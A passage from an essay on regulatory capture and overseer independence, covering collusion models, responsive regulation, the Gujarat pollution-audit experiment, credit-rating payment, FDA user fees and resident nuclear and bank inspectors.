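Another way to reduce the stake is to limit the agency's discretion, which Laffont and Tirole measured by how far decisions depend on its reports. Suppose a monopoly serves two groups of customers, and one costs less to serve. If prices depend on the agency's report about which group that is, the customers have a reason to influence the report. Laffont and Tirole found that Congress should impose a single price when the difference in cost is small. That price will be slightly wrong for both groups, but neither gains by corrupting the report. When the difference is large, a single price becomes too wasteful.

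The extreme case is to refuse to deal with any firm that can't produce at low cost. A firm with good technology then gains nothing by pretending to have bad technology, so S is zero. In the version with only two technologies, the agency has nothing left to report. But when the technology really is bad, the public goes without the service.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency can hide evidence from Congress but can't invent it, so the only groups with a reason to bribe it are those that benefit when Congress is uninformed. These may include people who live near a polluting plant, because an uninformed Congress orders less output and the plant then pollutes less. Consumers who want more output benefit when Congress is informed, so they have no reason to pay the agency to hide evidence. This result corrects the common idea that whichever group will pay most captures the regulator. The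 journal version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), likewise concluded that a group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation.

### Four rules and the terms they change

Nobody can measure k or W precisely, but the condition does show the direction a reform should take. Reformers often propose having a third party select and pay the overseer, fixing fees in advance, giving overseers long terms, and having a second overseer do back-checks, which repeat measurements to test the first overseer's report. The figures below are invented, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

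| Rule | Term it changes | New value | Reward still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | k = 0.6, S = 100, W = 50 | 110 |
| A third party selects and pays | W falls, because the overseen party can't cancel the contract | W = 20 | 80 |
| Fees are fixed in advance | k falls, because the overseen party can't hide a reward in a generous fee | k = 0.5 | 70 |
| Terms are long | W falls again, because renewal is a distant worry | W = 10 | 60 |
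| A second overseer back-checks | q rises from 0 to 0.3, with a penalty F of 200 | qF = 60 | 0 |

A fee that is the same whatever the overseer finds doesn't reward it for reporting bad news, so R is zero. In this example, the overseer would still be better off by 60 staying silent under the first three rules. Fixed fees therefore need to be combined with back-checks and a real penalty. Researchers tried a similar combination with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. W stays above zero throughout because the overseen party still holds the files and can make the overseer's work slow and unpleasant.

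The rule on selection and pay helps only if the third party wants the truth. Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress tries to maximise social welfare, and admitted that this was an oversimplification. A new paymaster may lower W for one threat but create another threat. For example, the White House budget office is outside the departments that inspectors general check, but it still cut off their council's money.

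Long terms protect a captured overseer as well as an honest one. In later work described in the Academy's survey, Tirole and Eric Maskin argued for long-serving experts, such as judges, where decisions need a lot of expertise, and for officials with limited terms where the public can judge the results fairly quickly. Tirole's 1986 paper also suggested that long relationships make collusion easier. A reasonable compromise may be to give overseers long appointments but move them regularly between companies, so that they have less reason to fear for their jobs and less time to build up favours with any one company.

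Back-checks have the clearest theoretical support. Kofman and Lawarree compared internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. Shareholders can send the external auditor at random to check the internal one, which is much cheaper than sending the external auditor every time. But Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor is honest, and a back-checker who hopes for work from the same company depends on that company too.

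Some of the later models are more pessimistic. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) showed that when a principal can't commit in advance to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with stiff sanctions on fraud. Auditing more often may not help either. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, found that the frequency of audits makes no difference if a colluding auditor can only conceal evidence, but that both frequency and accuracy help if the auditor can falsify it. Bonuses also need care when overseers can falsify evidence, since those who earn more for bad news may start to invent it.

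### Evidence that the supervisor cannot find

All of these rules assume that the evidence exists and that the supervisor can find it. Laffont and Tirole assumed that the agency's budget for investigation fixes the chance of finding it, which leaves out the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They found that the principal can ignore such deals if the supervisor is likely to find information cheaply.

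A rough calculation, leaving out threats and penalties, suggests why. Suppose a search costs the supervisor c and succeeds with probability p. Searching and then telling the truth is worth pR − c. The agent will pay up to pS to prevent the search, and that offer is worth pkS to the supervisor. The supervisor therefore searches only if

R ≥ kS + c/p

With the earlier figures and a search that costs 4, a supervisor with an 80% chance of success needs a reward of 65. If the chance falls to 5%, the supervisor needs 140. The necessary reward grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. At zero, no reward is large enough, because the supervisor will never have anything to exchange for it.

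An agent that decides what evidence it produces can push p towards zero. It can withhold records from the supervisor, as Homeland Security did with the database it closed to Cuffari's auditors. It can also avoid creating them, for instance by never running a test that might go badly. None of the four rules prevents this. A well-paid auditor with a secure job would honestly report finding nothing, and a back-checker who relied on the same records would agree.

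Laffont and Tirole's most drastic option, refusing to deal with the firm, is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't rely on the supervisor to find anything. Like a drug regulator, the principal can withhold approval until the agent proves its case. But the principal must be willing to go without what the agent provides, and a government can't shut down its border agency just because an auditor lacks access to the agency's computer systems.

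## The view that some dependence is tolerable and useful

An overseer who can't get the evidence from outside may do better by working more closely with the people who hold it. The engineers who run a plant know which valves stick, and much of that knowledge isn't in any document an inspector could demand. They are more likely to mention it to someone they see every week and expect to treat them fairly. An overseer who avoids this contact to stay independent also loses the knowledge, and people who hold the third view think the independence is often not worth that loss.

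The political scientist Nolan McCarty made a version of this argument about complex industries, as Moss and Carpenter describe in the conclusion to their book on capture. Regulators of these industries need specialised information from the firms, and the firms can use that need to their advantage. The resulting rules may favour industry even when the regulators are doing their best for the public. But the realistic alternatives may be banning the activity or leaving it unregulated, and either could be worse.

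### What counts as proof of capture

Anyone who defends closeness needs a way to tell it apart from capture. The strict definition that Carpenter and Moss proposed leads to three demands on a person who alleges capture:

1. State what the public interest is in this case, in terms that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
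3. Show that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Many accusations show only that an industry gained from regulation. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. For example, W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust once they complied. He inferred that the firms valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support for the limits or the general difficulty of changing American law could also explain why they stopped.

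Some famous cases look weak by this standard. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and scholars later attributed the decision to pressure from established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the pressure was improper. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the refusal.

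The standard is very demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to American air routes, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. The requirement of intent is especially hard to apply to dependent overseers. An inspector who avoids a subject because he might lose his access leaves no record of anyone pressing him. Examiners may also come to share a firm's outlook just by working beside its staff. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition it counts as capture only if the firms set out to produce it.

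Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit. Moss and Carpenter put this as a formula. If B is the benefit of a regulation, K its cost and C the loss due to capture, capture is strong when

B − K − C < η

where η is the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and η is zero. Capture stays weak until it destroys more than 40. If it destroys 15, the public still gains 25, and the sensible response is to reform the agency and keep the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most captured agencies are in this position. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter gave American regulation of medical devices as an example.

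The formula compares captured oversight with no oversight, which is a low bar. A less dependent overseer might deliver most of the missing 15 for very little money. The comparison is also harder to make for auditors and others whose main product is information, because a falsely reassuring audit can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid, whereas a lenient safety rule still prevents some accidents.

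### Cooperation backed by a threat

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) asked when an agency can safely cooperate with the firms it regulates. They proposed that an agency should start with persuasion and, only if a firm fails to respond, escalate through warnings, fines and prosecution to revoking its licence. When the firm improves, the agency should return to milder measures. They called this an enforcement pyramid because the agency would use the harsher measures at the top less often. They expected an agency with a severe final sanction to need it rarely.

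The reasoning comes from a pollution example by the political scientist John Scholz. Its figures are the tons of sulphur kept out of the air each year and the firm's yearly costs.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

A single encounter is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. The two sides therefore end up with 75 tons at $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

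Repeated encounters can solve this problem if the agency plays tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the firm's last move. A firm that starts evading saves $1 million immediately but pays $1 million more in every later round than if it had cooperated. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Ignoring interest, the firm therefore has no expected gain from evading once δ reaches one half. The agency faces the same threshold if the firm also plays tit for tat, since betraying a cooperative firm gains 25 tons once and loses 25 tons in each later round. An inspector who will return next month can therefore reach an understanding with the firm that wouldn't be possible on a one-time visit.

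As Tirole suggested, long relationships also make collusion easier. They let an official collect bribes regularly, and they give both sides time to find out whether they can trust each other to keep a corrupt bargain. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite, which found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they regulated few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited heavily from the industry. Cooperation should develop in those conditions, but capture theory predicts the same pattern. Rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion would reduce the risk of corruption but also make cooperation harder.

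The evidence that the threat at the top of the pyramid works is mixed. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing-home sector and compared their answers with official compliance records. They found partial support for the idea that executives comply more when they think inspectors will detect violations, but none for the idea that the likelihood or severity of punishment matters. Regulators in this sector had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the result doesn't refute the pyramid. It suggests, though, that an overseer who gives up information to gain bigger penalties may be making a mistake.

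### How much should an overseer care about the firm?

Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a little capture can be good for everyone. In their model, capture makes an agency value the firm's score as well as its own, with weight α on the firm's and 1 − α on its own. Suppose, for example, that each side scores 4 when both cooperate and 3 when neither does. If only one cooperates, it scores 0 and the other scores 5.

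Harsh treatment of a compliant firm is now worth 5(1 − α) to the agency, compared with 4 for cooperating, so the agency has no reason to be harsh once α exceeds 0.2. Leniency towards a firm that cheats is worth 5α, compared with 3 for punishing it, so the agency starts to tolerate cheating once α exceeds 0.6. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the agency cooperates with compliant firms and punishes cheats. A firm that expects this scores 4 by complying and 3 by cheating, so it complies.

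Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". Under Carpenter and Moss's definition it wouldn't be capture, because the public gains. In practice, the firm would prefer an α above 0.6 and will pay for the extra lobbying if it is cheap enough. Outsiders also can't observe α, because an agency with an α of 0.5 and one with an α of 0.7 would treat an honest firm the same way and differ only when a firm cheated.

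### Giving a third party the regulator's files

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed what they called tripartism, which brings in a public interest group to keep cooperation from turning into leniency. The group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Several Australian states had moved in this direction on workplace safety. Elected union representatives could accompany the inspector, question the company at the closing meeting, receive the inspection report and pursue enforcement if the inspector did not.

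A firm that wants leniency must then win over the group as well as the agency. Suppose leniency is worth $3 million to the firm and winning over each party costs $1 million. The firm would pay to capture an agency alone, but not an agency and three groups, which would cost $4 million. Groups can also be corrupt, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted group leaders to face rivals who could expose a bad deal and replace them.

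Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that their case was purely theoretical. A critical review, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objected that they underestimated how subtly interest groups exert influence. A union might, for instance, use its right to prosecute as leverage in a pay dispute. Groups also need money for lawyers and technical advisers. Ayres and Braithwaite thought tripartism would fail where the weaker party had no power or information of its own.

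Tripartism also does little about information dependence. Like a back-checker who relies on the same records, the public interest group won't see a document that the company has withheld. Union safety representatives are useful partly because they work in the plant and know things that were never recorded. A campaign group in the capital would mostly read the same papers as the regulator, so it could catch a regulator who ignored evidence more easily than a company that hid it.

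### The nursing-home inspectors

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examined whether closeness to an industry makes its inspectors more lenient. The study compared the attitudes of Australian nursing-home inspectors with their past jobs in the industry, their hopes of future jobs there and how toughly they enforced the standards.

They found three distinct attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the particular problems that homes had in meeting the standards, and some were not tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. A past job in the industry made no such difference to identification or sympathy, but wanting a future job there did.

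Inspectors' attitudes and career histories explained little about how toughly they enforced the standards. This is probably the most useful evidence for the third view, since it suggests that an inspector can sympathise with a manager and still mark the home down. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's background, and that restricting movement between the agency and the industry was a flawed policy.

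The result is less reassuring for two reasons. Tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time, so the agency could have become softer even if no inspector changed their mind. The study also compared inspectors with one another, so it would not have detected leniency shared by the whole inspectorate.

Economists still worry about officials later taking jobs in the industries they oversee. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that the prospect of a job, unlike a bribe, needs no explicit agreement that a whistleblower could expose, because officials can infer what to expect from how the industry treated their predecessors. But De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that banning these moves can cause other inefficiencies. An agency with such a ban may struggle to recruit people who understand the industry.

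### What the overseen party needs in return

An overseer can more safely be close to a company that also needs something from it. Emerson measured one side's advantage, the power imbalance, as the difference between the two parties' dependence on each other. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, argued that the sum, or mutual dependence, matters separately. If two parties each score 8 out of 10 for dependence on the other, their power imbalance is zero, as it is if they each score 2. But a breakdown in the relationship would badly hurt both parties in the first case, while in the second they could walk away.

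Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction on mergers between American public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. As Gulati and Sytch (2007) summarise the explanation, both conditions give a weaker firm a reason to merge with its stronger partner, but mutual dependence also helps the weaker firm overcome the partner's resistance.

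Mutual dependence only partly helps overseers. A company that needs its inspector has a reason to hand over files. But a merger ends a conflict by turning two parties into one, and the closest an inspector can come to merging is to start acting like the company's staff. High mutual dependence therefore predicts that the two sides will accommodate each other, but not whether the public will benefit. That depends largely on whether the company needs approval, credibility or legal cover.

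Approval gives an overseer the most direct power. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, can keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied that the drug is safe and effective. Daniel Carpenter said in a 2010 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA*, that companies abandon promising compounds midway through testing because they expect the agency to reject them. But needing approval doesn't give a company any reason to want a strict overseer, since a licence from a lax agency is just as valid and easier to get.

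Credibility gives a company a reason to want a strict overseer, at least if its customers can tell strict overseers from lax ones. Carpenter hypothesizes that the FDA's testing requirements make the drug market more trustworthy as well as safer, which helps companies with good drugs. If customers can't tell the difference, a company may settle for an overseer that only looks strict. Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Corrosive Capture* that a gatekeeper can also give the public false confidence.

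Companies that want legal cover need even less from an overseer. They need it to exist, but would rather it did very little. Richard Olney wrote in his 1892 letter that the Interstate Commerce Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also thought it would protect the railroads from harsher laws.

### An agency's own reputation

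An overseer may also resist pressure out of self-interest. In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2010) argued that the FDA owes much of its power to its reputation. Patients see it as a protector, scientists respect its accuracy and drug companies fear it. These beliefs help the agency keep its legal powers and persuade companies to comply before it issues any order. If it became known for approving drugs too easily, it could lose the support that makes it powerful. Its officials therefore have a selfish reason to be strict, even with companies whose data and cooperation they need.

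The agency's history fits this account fairly well. Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of its new powers. That opposition is hard to explain if the industry had captured the agency. But he also said that the agency's standing had slipped, and that the fees companies pay for drug reviews had made it look less independent. Companies' reputations may also influence the agency. According to the interviewer's summary of his book, Merck's reputation for scientific integrity may have swayed officials to approve the painkiller Vioxx despite early safety signals.

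A concern for reputation can also make officials timid. The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* describes how the economist Clare Leaver tested this on American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. If longer terms mainly let commissioners grow friendly with the utilities, commissioners with long terms should review prices less often. If commissioners mainly fear a damaging public fight, those with short terms should do fewer reviews, because they will soon need to impress another employer. Leaver found that shorter terms went with fewer reviews and higher household prices. This supports long appointments but counts against any general claim that reputation makes overseers brave. The effect probably depends on who complains loudest when the overseer makes a mistake. Drug regulators face grieving families as well as angry companies, while few households notice when a commission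 fails to review an electricity price.

### Overseers who work on site

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are a hard test for the third view because many of them work every day among the people they check. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and has stationed teams of examiners inside them. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision.

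Beim's report, based on interviews, described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. The search for consensus inside the New York Fed also weakened their findings. One person reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job. The report didn't compare examiners on site with examiners elsewhere, so we can't tell from it how much of the deference came from proximity. Some of the deference evidently came from the New York Fed's own management.

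Carmen Segarra, who joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked as its examiner at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. Some extracts concerned a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor called "legal but shady". After examiners had questioned Goldman about the deal, one of them worried that criticism would discourage the firm from disclosing such deals in future.

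That worry had some basis, because examiners learn more from a firm that volunteers information. But if they hold back criticism to keep the information coming, they get less use out of what they learn, and the firm gains a say in how they respond.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. It said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and that it makes personnel decisions on performance alone. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in April 2014 because the whistleblower law she relied on didn't cover her complaint, and did not rule on whether the supervision had been too soft.

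The published extracts came from one team and journalists selected them, but they resemble what Beim had described before Segarra arrived. The extracts and Beim's account together are good evidence of deference. They would still fail Carpenter and Moss's test, because they don't show that Goldman set out to make its examiners deferential. This seems more like a weakness in the test than a defence of the examiners.

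The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also puts resident inspectors in American nuclear power plants, but on stricter terms. The commission employs them and has limited their stay at any one plant, normally to seven years. Its ethics rules bar them, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in the companies that run the plants. Federal regulations require the plant's owner to give them a rent-free office and the same immediate access to the site that its regular employees have. The owner's staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

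These inspectors still depend on the owner for their office and their access, but the owner has almost no discretion over either. Evaluators who work inside AI companies by permission have no such protection. Nuclear inspectors can also look at pumps and gauges themselves, while a bank examiner often needs the bank's managers to explain a transaction. Ayres and Braithwaite's model would support the seven-year limit, since it leaves time for cooperation to develop but ends the relationship before it becomes permanent.

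Even so, resident inspectors can miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered corrosion that the resident inspectors had missed. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid in one place, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. Officials at headquarters agreed to the delay, so moving the resident inspectors off the site would not have prevented it.

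## Does changing who pays change what overseers report?

By law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses. When the commission is lenient with a plant, as it was with Davis-Besse, the fees are an obvious possible explanation. But a single case can't show whether they caused the leniency, because nobody saw how the same officials would have acted if the government had funded the commission.

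The three views predict different effects from changing who pays the overseer. If whoever controls the overseer's resources controls the overseer, reports should change a lot. If the terms of the job matter most, reports should improve only when the new terms also protect or reward accuracy. If closeness is useful, reports could get worse, because the overseer may lose information when the overseen party stops paying it. The best studies suggest that money matters, but that much of its influence comes from the overseen party's freedom to choose and rehire its overseer.

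### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to sample the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, the rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports.

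Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 factories that qualified for these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They left 240 on the old terms and put 233, chosen at random, on new ones:

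1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

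The researchers also had the colleges back-check some factories whose audits were still on the old terms, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, and they placed 73% just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found 59% of the factories above the limit and only 19% in that band. If the auditors' cluster had come from factories cutting pollution just enough to comply, the back-checks would have found the same cluster.

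Many auditors probably never took all the readings. Factories on the old terms reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

The new terms removed most of the false reporting. These approximate figures, worked out from the study's estimates, cover all the main air and water pollutants:

| | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
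| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year and fifteen in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare a firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory was on the new terms. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. We would expect this from Tirole's condition on rewards and side payments.

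Factories on the new terms also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, apparently because truthful reports exposed them to the board's harshest penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against readings less than one and a half times the limit.

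The emissions result is less secure than the result on reporting. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories on the old terms, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had a history of violations.

### Why the experiment does not isolate payment

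The researchers changed the rules all at once, so the experiment measures their combined effect. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a central pool pays the fee but factories still choose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will get more work. If the researchers assign auditors but nobody checks their work, an auditor can take the fee, skip the sampling and perhaps accept another payment from the factory.

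Some weaker evidence suggests which parts mattered. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at factories on the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. The pay may have caused this, but the researchers introduced it for every auditor on the new terms at once, so something else that happened at the same time could explain the jump. Back-checks may also have had a separate effect. Auditors on the old terms became more accurate after a back-check at one of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

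The higher fee probably had little effect by itself. It was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but proper sampling and travel cost an auditor about 26,000 more, so many auditors who did the work honestly gained nothing from the rise. If extra income had made audit firms more careful, those working under both systems should have improved in both.

The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors too. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost an extra $1,300 per factory and produced a benefit of $7,300. The reform was cheap, but the benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

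India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules under which registered auditors are randomly assigned to projects. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and the clause that makes an agency responsible for monitoring auditors doesn't specify how many measurements the agency should repeat. Another clause lets auditors take on audits assigned by a project's own developer. If developers can choose auditors for a large share of the work, auditors will still be able to profit from a reputation for leniency. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules on other grounds, arguing that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

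### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the grades, and a borrower with a better grade pays less interest. The two largest American agencies, Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P), once charged investors for ratings. In 1970, Moody's started charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

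That four-year gap allows a fairly clean comparison, because for a while the two agencies rated the same bonds while different people paid them. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's as the yardstick. If S and M are the two agencies' average ratings, on a scale where higher numbers are better, the effect of the switch is

(S after − S before) − (M after − M before)

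Suppose S&P's average rating rises from 10.0 to 10.5 while Moody's rises from 10.2 to 10.5. Moody's 0.3 rise reflects a general improvement in bonds, so only the remaining 0.2 of S&P's rise is due to the switch. Comparing ratings of the same bonds removes the effects of changes in the economy or in the kinds of company that borrow.

Among bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid it instead. Jiang and colleagues estimated in a 2011 summary that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That rise lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

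The average rise in S&P's ratings was modest, at a fifth of a category. But Jiang and colleagues found it only in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had most reason to please the issuer. A general improvement in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

The comparison relies on one agency that changed who paid it on one date, so it would also capture the effect of anything else that changed at S&P in 1974. It also doesn't show which ratings were right. S&P's ratings rose to the level of those from an agency that issuers were already paying, and its earlier ratings may have been too harsh.

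*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports the reading that S&P raised its ratings because it had learned good news. It argues that a contract with an issuer should give an agency more private information, as supporters of close oversight would expect. It found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher future profits.

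Both studies could be right. An agency that sees companies' plans may get better at telling which ones will default, and still rate its paying clients generously. Default records can show that an agency has improved at ranking companies, but they are less useful for judging whether it is slightly generous to all of them, since few rated companies default in any one year. More generally, overseers paid by those they oversee may be better informed but also more lenient.

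Charging the users of a report doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade higher-yield bonds. Some investors have to hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so they gain when a high-yield bond gets a good rating. The paper is a draft about one small agency, but its logic is sound.

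### Repeat business

When an issuer pays for a rating, it becomes a client the agency can lose. The 1974 switch therefore changed both who paid and how much the agency gained by keeping the issuer happy. Later research separates these two changes a little by comparing companies that all pay but have been clients for different lengths of time.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies. They defaulted no less often, although they should have if the agency rated them higher because it knew them better and had good reason to trust them. The benefit was also larger for companies with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to pressure it, and investors paid less for their bonds, which suggests that investors recognized the ratings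 were too high.

Companies choose how long to stay with an agency, so those with long relationships may differ in ways Mählmann couldn't observe. Even so, the default rates count against the view that closeness mainly improves the agency's information, and fit better with Mählmann's suggestion that long-standing clients learn to game the process. If that is right, the problem would need a different remedy from changing who pays, such as moving clients between analysts.

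A comparison within one rating agency also suggests that the staff's distance from the client matters. Duflo and colleagues cite work by John Griffin and Dragon Tang on collateralised debt obligations, securities made from bundles of other debts. The same clients ultimately funded two teams at the agency, but the team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team with a business role. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

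### Drug companies pay for reviews they cannot shop for

Drug companies pay the FDA, but they can't choose a different agency to review an American application. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company owes a fee when it applies to sell a new drug, whether or not the FDA approves it. In recent years, industry fees have supplied nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of what it spends on human drugs.

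A single company has little power over this money, since the law sets the fee and the agency has many other payers. The industry as a whole has more, because the law expires every five years and the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the industry before Congress votes.

In exchange for the fees, the agency accepts deadlines. It aims to finish most reviews of new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for drugs that seem especially valuable. In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Withdrawals are rare, so a wide interval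 is expected.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own figures showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues defended the link, and Carpenter returned to it in later work. The dispute leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

The effect that Carpenter and his colleagues found, if real, is an effect of deadlines. Reviewers may rush in the tenth month because they are worried about missing a target, and they might do the same if a government grant came with the same deadline. The fees also paid for more reviewers, which should have made careful work easier. And because companies paid fees for drugs in both groups, the comparison couldn't show whether fees made reviewers more lenient towards the whole industry.

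The current version of the law expires at the end of September 2027, and the government must send Congress its recommendations for the next version by 15 January 2027. The industry's money probably has the most influence in the negotiations over that next version, because they cover how the agency works and how quickly, whereas decisions on particular drugs come later. An individual company that dislikes its reviewer still cannot choose another one.

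### State and federal bank supervisors

American banks have more choice, because they can get a charter, the legal permission to operate, from either a state or the federal government. A state-chartered bank is supervised by the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). State departments fund their supervision with fees from the banks, while neither federal body charges these banks for examinations.

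*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. Comparing state banks with federal banks would be misleading, because banks that want lenient treatment may pick lenient supervisors. The study relies on a rule that makes state and federal examiners take turns at many state banks, normally every 12 or 18 months. Congress had encouraged this arrangement in 1994 to reduce paperwork. Because the examiners rotate on a timetable, a bank's health doesn't affect which one comes next.

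Examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. In data from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to 3 or worse, which signal concern, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. On average, switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the typical variation in that bank's ratings.

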